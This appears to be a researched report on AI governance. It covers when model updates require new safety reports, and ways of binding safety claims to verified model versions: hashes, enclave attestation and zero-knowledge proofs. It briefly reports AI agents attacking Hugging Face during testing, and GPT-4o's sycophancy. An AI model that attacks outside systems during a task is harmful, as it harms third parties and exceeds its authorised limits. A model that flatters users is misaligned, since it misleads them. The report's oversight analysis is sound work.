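California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

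The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must explain how they determine when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The law itself doesn't define "substantially modified" or specify which tests to run. Developers must follow their own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

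OpenAI's designated framework under this law, the Frontier Governance Framework, doesn't use the phrase "substantially modified". Its passage on updating Model Reports covers only models subject to the EU AI Act, and its lighter tests are optional. So a reader in California can't tell from the framework whether the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, required a new report. OpenAI published a system card for that update, but it's unclear whether it thought it had to.

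This is a weakness, because the law relies on the company to supply the definition, and a company can't be held to a standard it hasn't stated. Leaving the definition to the company does have a reasonable purpose, since legislators would have struggled to write a numerical test that suits every model, and a bad one could have delayed urgent repairs.

The state's most visible enforcement action is the lawsuit California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face during testing in July. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. In his office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing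 advanced models without necessary safeguards. The allegations concern how OpenAI tests models, not how it updates models that people already use, so the case may never clarify what counts as a substantial modification.

The dispute over evidence is more relevant to undisclosed updates. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified. An investigation into an undisclosed update would depend on similar internal records, especially test results from before and after the change. If a regulator with subpoena power has trouble getting such records, a customer is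 unlikely to get them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's approach closely, and it will probably raise the same question about what makes a modification substantial.

### Four changes put to the test

The table applies the rules to four changes that a company might make without renaming a model. The answers are interpretations of the texts, not rulings by a regulator. The table omits Anthropic because its periodic reports don't depend on a particular change.

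| Change | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind's framework | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality update by fine-tuning | Only if capability rises unexpectedly or safeguards weaken | Only with new capabilities or materially better performance | Yes, if it materially undermines the case that risks are acceptable | Open: is the model "substantially modified"? |
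| New system prompt | Only if the earlier reports no longer apply | Unlikely | Open: it can change propensities, but how much is material? | Open, but doubtful if the weights stay the same |
| Changed router | Only as a significant change in deployment | Unlikely unless performance rises | Open: possibly a material change in how the model is used | Open: the law concerns models, not traffic between them |
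| Lower default reasoning effort | No | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The personality update is the most likely of the four to trigger a rule because it creates a new checkpoint, but the company still has to connect the change to a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's four categories of systemic risk under the EU rules are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Sycophancy is closest to harmful manipulation, which OpenAI describes as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with election interference as an example. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user doesn't fit that description well. OpenAI also calls its approach to this category exploratory, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

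The April 2025 version of GPT-4o would probably have triggered none of these rules, even if they had all been in force, because nothing suggests that it was close to enabling a mass-casualty attack. OpenAI's later promise to block launches over personality problems is more relevant to such a case than any of the laws, but it is voluntary.

A new system prompt is harder to classify because it can change which requests a model refuses without changing the model itself. The rules written around models and their capabilities barely cover it. The Preparedness Framework could apply if the new prompt removed an instruction that a Safeguards Report relied on. If the prompt only made answers shorter, OpenAI would have no reason under the framework to run new tests, even though a similar instruction made Claude Code worse at programming.

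A company can make a product less safe by changing only how its router divides dangerous questions between two models, and the reports on both models will still be accurate. The Preparedness Framework would require a new evaluation only if the company regarded the new split as a significant change in deployment conditions that makes a report inapplicable. That reading is defensible if the router sends biology questions to a model with weaker protections. It is less convincing if the router sends more people to the better protected model, although heavier traffic could still strain the monitoring that the Safeguards Report describes.

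Lowering the default reasoning effort triggers the least re-evaluation because OpenAI tests dangerous capabilities at the highest settings, so a lower default can't make the model more dangerous than it was when tested. The Code similarly mentions an *increase* in the computation a model uses to answer, because more thinking can make a model more capable. But for ordinary users, a model that thinks less may invent more facts or overlook a warning sign in a health question, and that change counts as harmless under rules based only on greater capability.

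Abraham and Bucknall trace this pattern to undefined terms such as "material" and "substantial", and to duties that apply mainly to the model, when much of what changes is outside it. They propose more specific triggers. Vague terms are part of the problem, but clearer ones would not be enough, because a rule that precisely defined a material increase in biological risk would still not cover sycophancy.

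### Medical software and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed way of handling software that keeps changing. The maker of an FDA-cleared medical device ordinarily needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has also allowed the maker to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how each will be made and tested, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new clearance, as long as it follows the plan. For example, the plan for a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals if the program still catches at least 92% of strokes on a fixed test. Using the program to look for tumors would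 require a new submission. An AI company could similarly specify at launch that personality updates may go ahead only if refusal and sycophancy scores stay within a stated margin of the launch version. The company would then have to choose the tests and the acceptable loss before it knew the results, and someone outside the company would have approved both. The comparison is limited because a stroke detector has one narrow purpose and a chatbot has thousands, so no plan could list every behavior worth protecting. OpenAI's plan for GPT-4o in 2024 would probably have omitted sycophancy, just as its launch tests did.

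## Proposals to tie safety claims to verifiable model versions

Approving tests in advance protects users only if outsiders can tell which version of a model passed them. *Version binding* is a stated and checkable link between a published evaluation and one immutable version. Proposals range from better labels, which outsiders must take entirely on the provider's word, to cryptographic proofs, which require little trust in the provider but are much harder to produce.

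### Names and records

The easiest proposals to implement concern how models are named. A company would put the exact identifier of the tested snapshot in its system card, publish a dated table showing which snapshot each alias pointed to, and return the snapshot's identifier with every answer. An auditor could then use the identifier from any answer to find the system card that lists it.

The table alone isn't enough, because two people who use the same alias at the same moment may get different snapshots during a gradual release, and a router may use several in one conversation. Only an identifier attached to each answer covers these cases, and it must name the model that answered, which may differ from the one the customer requested.

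These steps would take providers little effort, since they already need to know which weights to load. They would also settle many of the questions that OpenAI's documents leave open, such as which versions of GPT-4o its system card described and which model "chat-latest" meant in November 2026. Such questions can arise without anyone lying, but names give no protection against a company that lies or loads the wrong file by mistake.

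### Hashes of the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. The same file always produces the same string, changing a single bit produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. A company can therefore publish the hash of a model's weights in the system card without revealing the weights.

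Replicate already identifies its hosted models by hash and keeps old versions available through its API. Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that Replicate is serving a bit-identical version. But the hash alone can't prove this, because a customer can't see which file the server loaded. A dishonest host could return the right hash and run a different model.

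A published hash makes a false claim easier to expose later. A regulator that obtains the stored weights can compute their hash and compare it with the one in the card, so the company can't present a different file as the one it tested.

A hash also changes whenever the weights do, whether through quantization or a single step of fine-tuning, and comparing two hashes does not show how much the behavior changed. A company that serves a model in several numerical formats would have to publish a hash for each and state which ones it tested.

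### Comparing answers with a reference copy

Someone who holds a copy of the evaluated weights can check whether a provider's answers are consistent with them. Comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't work well, because servers running the same weights can produce different text. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) measures how far into an answer the outputs of different inference programs first diverge from a reference run.

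*DiFR* (2025) proposes a check that tolerates such differences. The provider and the checker share the seed for the random draws, and the check then works as follows:

1. The provider generates an answer using the shared seed.
2. The checker feeds the prompt and the whole answer into the reference copy in one pass. Processing the tokens in parallel often gives three to five times the throughput of generating them.
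3. At each position, the checker uses the seed to work out which token the reference copy would have picked.
4. The checker measures how far the provider's tokens depart from those picks over many positions, allowing for some rounding error.

Suppose the reference copy gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, and the shared random number is 0.55. The reference copy picks "yes" because 0.55 is below 0.60. An honest server whose rounding gives 60.1% also picks "yes", but an altered model that gives 52% picks "no". Without the shared random number, any of the three could easily pick "no", so that answer would be little evidence of an altered model.

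In one variant, the provider also sends compressed activations, the numbers a model computes between its layers. According to MATS, a research training program, this variant detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) from two output tokens.

For a closed model, the company would have to give an auditor access to a copy, and users would have to trust the auditor. The checks also cover only the answers the auditor examines, and the allowance for rounding could hide a very small change.

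*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that does not require the client to hold the weights. The provider commits to all the activations behind an answer, and the client inspects a few of them. On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a full cryptographic proof for the same model. The faster method gives a weaker guarantee because it assumes that a different model's activations can be distinguished from the correct ones.

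### Attested audits in secure hardware

With secure hardware, users mostly have to trust the hardware's maker instead of the provider. A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is an isolated, encrypted part of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. It can produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of which software it is running. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to connect a safety test to the answers that users later receive.

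Suppose a company wants to show that its model refuses 82% of a set of unsafe requests:

1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test. The evaluator sends the test to an enclave in encrypted form, and the company does the same with the weights, so neither sees the other's files.
2. The enclave computes the hash of the weights, H, runs the test and gets the score of 82%.
3. It signs a statement that links H, the hash of the test and the score. The statement goes into a public log, and the company prints H and the score in the system card.
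4. To serve the model, the company loads the weights into a second enclave, which computes their hash and stops if it isn't H.
5. The user's software checks the signature, the enclave's software and H against the public log. It then sends a prompt and receives an answer with a signed statement linking H, the prompt, the answer and the score.

The user now has good evidence that the tested weights produced the answer. But suppose the company changes only the system prompt, from one that emphasizes refusal to one that emphasizes direct answers, and the enclave loads that prompt as ordinary text after it starts. The weights still have the hash H, so the user's check passes. A shift of the size Gupta and Tanwisuth measured between such prompts would lower refusals of unsafe requests from about 82% to 74%, so the certified score would no longer apply.

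In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the signed statement also covers the software image that the enclave starts from. Building the system prompt into that image would expose the change, but a company that edits its prompt often may prefer to load it separately. A general solution is to hash the whole configuration:

C = Hash(H ‖ h_prompt ‖ h_classifiers ‖ h_router ‖ h_settings)

Here ‖ joins the strings, and each h is the hash of one component. The evaluator tests the complete system, and the company publishes C in the card. A new system prompt changes h_prompt and therefore C, so the user's check fails. If the company also publishes the component hashes, the user can see that only the prompt changed. The prompt can stay secret, though the company should add a random string to it before hashing so that nobody can confirm a guess at its text.

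The blogger Grace Kind draws a similar distinction between model integrity (the requested model produced the output) and input integrity (the model received exactly the input the customer sent). *PAL\*M* (2026), which uses Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 chip, lists configuration parameters among the inputs a requester can specify for an attestation. A company cannot attest to every part of a product this way. For example, it can hash the code of a web search tool but not the pages the tool will return next week.

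Attestation can also be slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, quantized to four bits, in an enclave on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It generated 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the price of running the unquantized model on a graphics processor (GPU), which generated 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000. The 21.7-fold overhead given in the paper's introduction compares GPUs with ordinary processors that were not running an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as fivefold on GPUs that support enclaves, but they didn't build that version.

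They also let a company test a quantized model and deploy the original, with an attestation that the quantized model came from the original. The attestation doesn't show that the two behave alike. In their tests, the enclave's quantized model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge exam and the unquantized model scored 58.9%, so safety scores might differ too. Researchers have also found attacks on enclaves, and a successful attack could let a company forge the evidence or could leak the company's weights.

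### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing private inputs such as the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual components. The company first commits to the weights with a short fingerprint, then writes the model's operations as equations between whole numbers. Functions that are hard to write this way become lookups in a fixed table. The checker sends random challenges, and a company that cheated on any equation would almost certainly give an inconsistent reply. One common method, sumcheck, verifies a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

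In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied such proofs to published test results. For each test question, the company publishes the model's answer, a proof and the hash of the weights. Anyone can then recompute the score and confirm that the same weights produced every answer. A user can later ask for a proof of an answer to their own question and compare its hash with the published one. The method was far too slow for commercial models. Each proof took 2,781 seconds for a language model with only 250,000 parameters, and every generated token required a separate proof.

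Since then, researchers have made proofs practical for much larger models. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype tested on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), citing Anthropic's paper, reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

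FlashProve still used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software running the same model, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. It handles at most 1,024 tokens and can't check random sampling. By default, each proof covers a single generated token.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a rival system that proves whole replies, including random sampling and the decision to stop. It proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. Unlike FlashProve, it doesn't hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable as built suits only open models.

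| System | Largest language model tested | Reported speed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave of Schnabl and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit | 1.84 tokens per second, including the answer itself | Requires trust in the hardware vendor |
| Proofs of South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | Far too slow for commercial models |
| zkLLM, as listed by Xia and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Proves one pass over a text |
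| Sable, by Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Doesn't hide the weights; 135 MiB proof |
| FlashProve, as reported by Help Net Security | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens per second | At most 1,024 tokens; no random sampling |

The speeds in the table come from different hardware and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Other systems reduce the work by proving only part of a model's computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of the layers and reports a result for Llama-2-70B, but from a single run.

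The cost objection is strongest if a company has to prove every answer. South and colleagues suggest answering immediately and producing the proof later, either for every answer or only when someone challenges one. If a company uses a different model for a share s of its answers, and users challenge k answers at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If the company used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching it, but only a 3% chance if it did so for one answer in 10,000. The company must commit to its answers before it learns which ones users will challenge. If a proof takes 72 times the ordinary GPU time, proving one answer in a thousand would add only about 7% to the company's computing.

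A harder problem is that these proofs apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while companies normally serve models that use floating-point arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinarily generated replies matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked a different top token from the original at almost 14% of positions in a standard text. On two newer Qwen models, Solberg's versions stayed within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and math, but neither test measures refusals. A company that wanted to prove a safety claim would therefore have to run its safety evaluation on the whole-number model and serve that model to users.

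Sable proves that certain weights produced a reply from a given prompt. If the company had added hidden instructions through a system prompt, the proof would fail for a user who entered only their own message. For the proof to succeed, the company would have to disclose the system prompt or prove that it used a hidden prompt it had committed to. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, is meant to cover hidden prompts and the reasoning budget, but its proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. A proof about the model also can't reveal that the company has switched off a separate safety classifier.

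Researchers can also prove how a model changed. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves individual fine-tuning steps on models of up to 13 billion parameters, though proving a step takes about a thousand times as much computation as running it. A company could use the system to show that an update came from declared training data. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken refusals, so such a proof wouldn't replace a safety test.

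No company has announced that it will offer such proofs for a commercial model. According to Ticong, Anthropic describes FlashProve's code as an unmaintained research artifact. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* notes that developers would have to publish a fingerprint for every model they release.

### Rules for responding to a change

Version binding can show that a system has changed, but someone still has to decide what should happen next. The triggers that Abraham and Bucknall propose are of three kinds:

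| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change on a benchmark suite, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | A large enough change in answers to a big set of fixed prompts, for example in meaning or format | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, document retrieval, routing, tools, reasoning budget or tokenizer | Record the change publicly within a fixed period |

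The component trigger would fill the clearest gap in existing rules. A company would have to disclose that it had lowered its default reasoning effort or changed its router, even if it considered the change harmless. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably have set off the drift trigger, because the new version answered in a very different style. But it would have led to a new safety evaluation only if the fixed safety test had covered sycophancy.

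Abraham and Bucknall don't settle where the thresholds should lie, which is a statistical problem as well as a political one. Detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 1% to 2% takes 2,300 prompts per version, so a company that used far fewer could comply fully and still learn little.

Companies might object that such rules would delay urgent safety patches. The component trigger need not delay them, because a company could release a new classifier immediately and record it afterwards, withholding details that would help attackers until the repair was complete. A full evaluation takes longer, so a sensible rule would let an emergency patch go out first and set a deadline for the results. Hash checks would need a similar exception, because software that rejected every configuration without a complete evaluation would also reject the patch. To avoid this, a public log could list the new configuration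 as "patched, evaluation pending".

Too many notices would also be a problem, because a large provider may adjust its classifiers and prompts every few days, and customers would soon stop reading about it. Most of these records should go into a log that software can search, with direct notices only for changes that set off the capability trigger. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine providers offer a changelog that software can read.

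A company could also game fixed tests by training its model to do well on the known prompts while its behavior on others got worse. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders access to private ones, which they expect to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Attested audits could help, since the enclave hides the questions from the company. Auditors could also choose the inputs themselves. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proofs in which the developer commits to the weights once, at publication, and reuses the commitment in later audits. According to Xia and colleagues, these proofs can certify that a model reaches a claimed result on inputs the auditor chose. Proving the covered operations took an estimated 131 seconds for a 512-token audit of a 13-billion-parameter model.

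### Outside testing and continuing audits

Independent testers need legal protection as well as technical means, because some providers' terms may prohibit benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose a *safe harbor*, a rule that would protect outsiders who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period.

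Two of these conditions need care. If testers had to notify the provider in advance, the provider could give them a better version than other customers get, so notice should come after the test unless version binding can rule this out. A strict ban on commercial purposes might also exclude professional auditors, who charge for their work. Providers have a legitimate interest in stopping competitors from copying their models, but a safe harbor could exclude competitors without excluding paid auditors.

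An audit at launch, like a system card, can be out of date the next day if the model changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026), which Abraham and Bucknall cite, calls for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies. Auditors of a model that changes often would need continuing access. They could rerun a short test whenever the configuration hash changed and a longer one whenever a capability trigger went off. FlashProve could support this work, since Anthropic says one of its uses is to let outside evaluators confirm that they are testing the model the public gets.

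A safety claim tied to the hash of a whole configuration also stops covering the current product once the company serves a different configuration. The company can still say that configuration C refused 82% of the unsafe requests, but it has to show that the result holds for the new configuration before applying it to the current product. An expiry date would also help, because a hash can miss changes in components it doesn't cover, and Facchini's results for GPT-4.1 shifted within a year while the identifier stayed the same.
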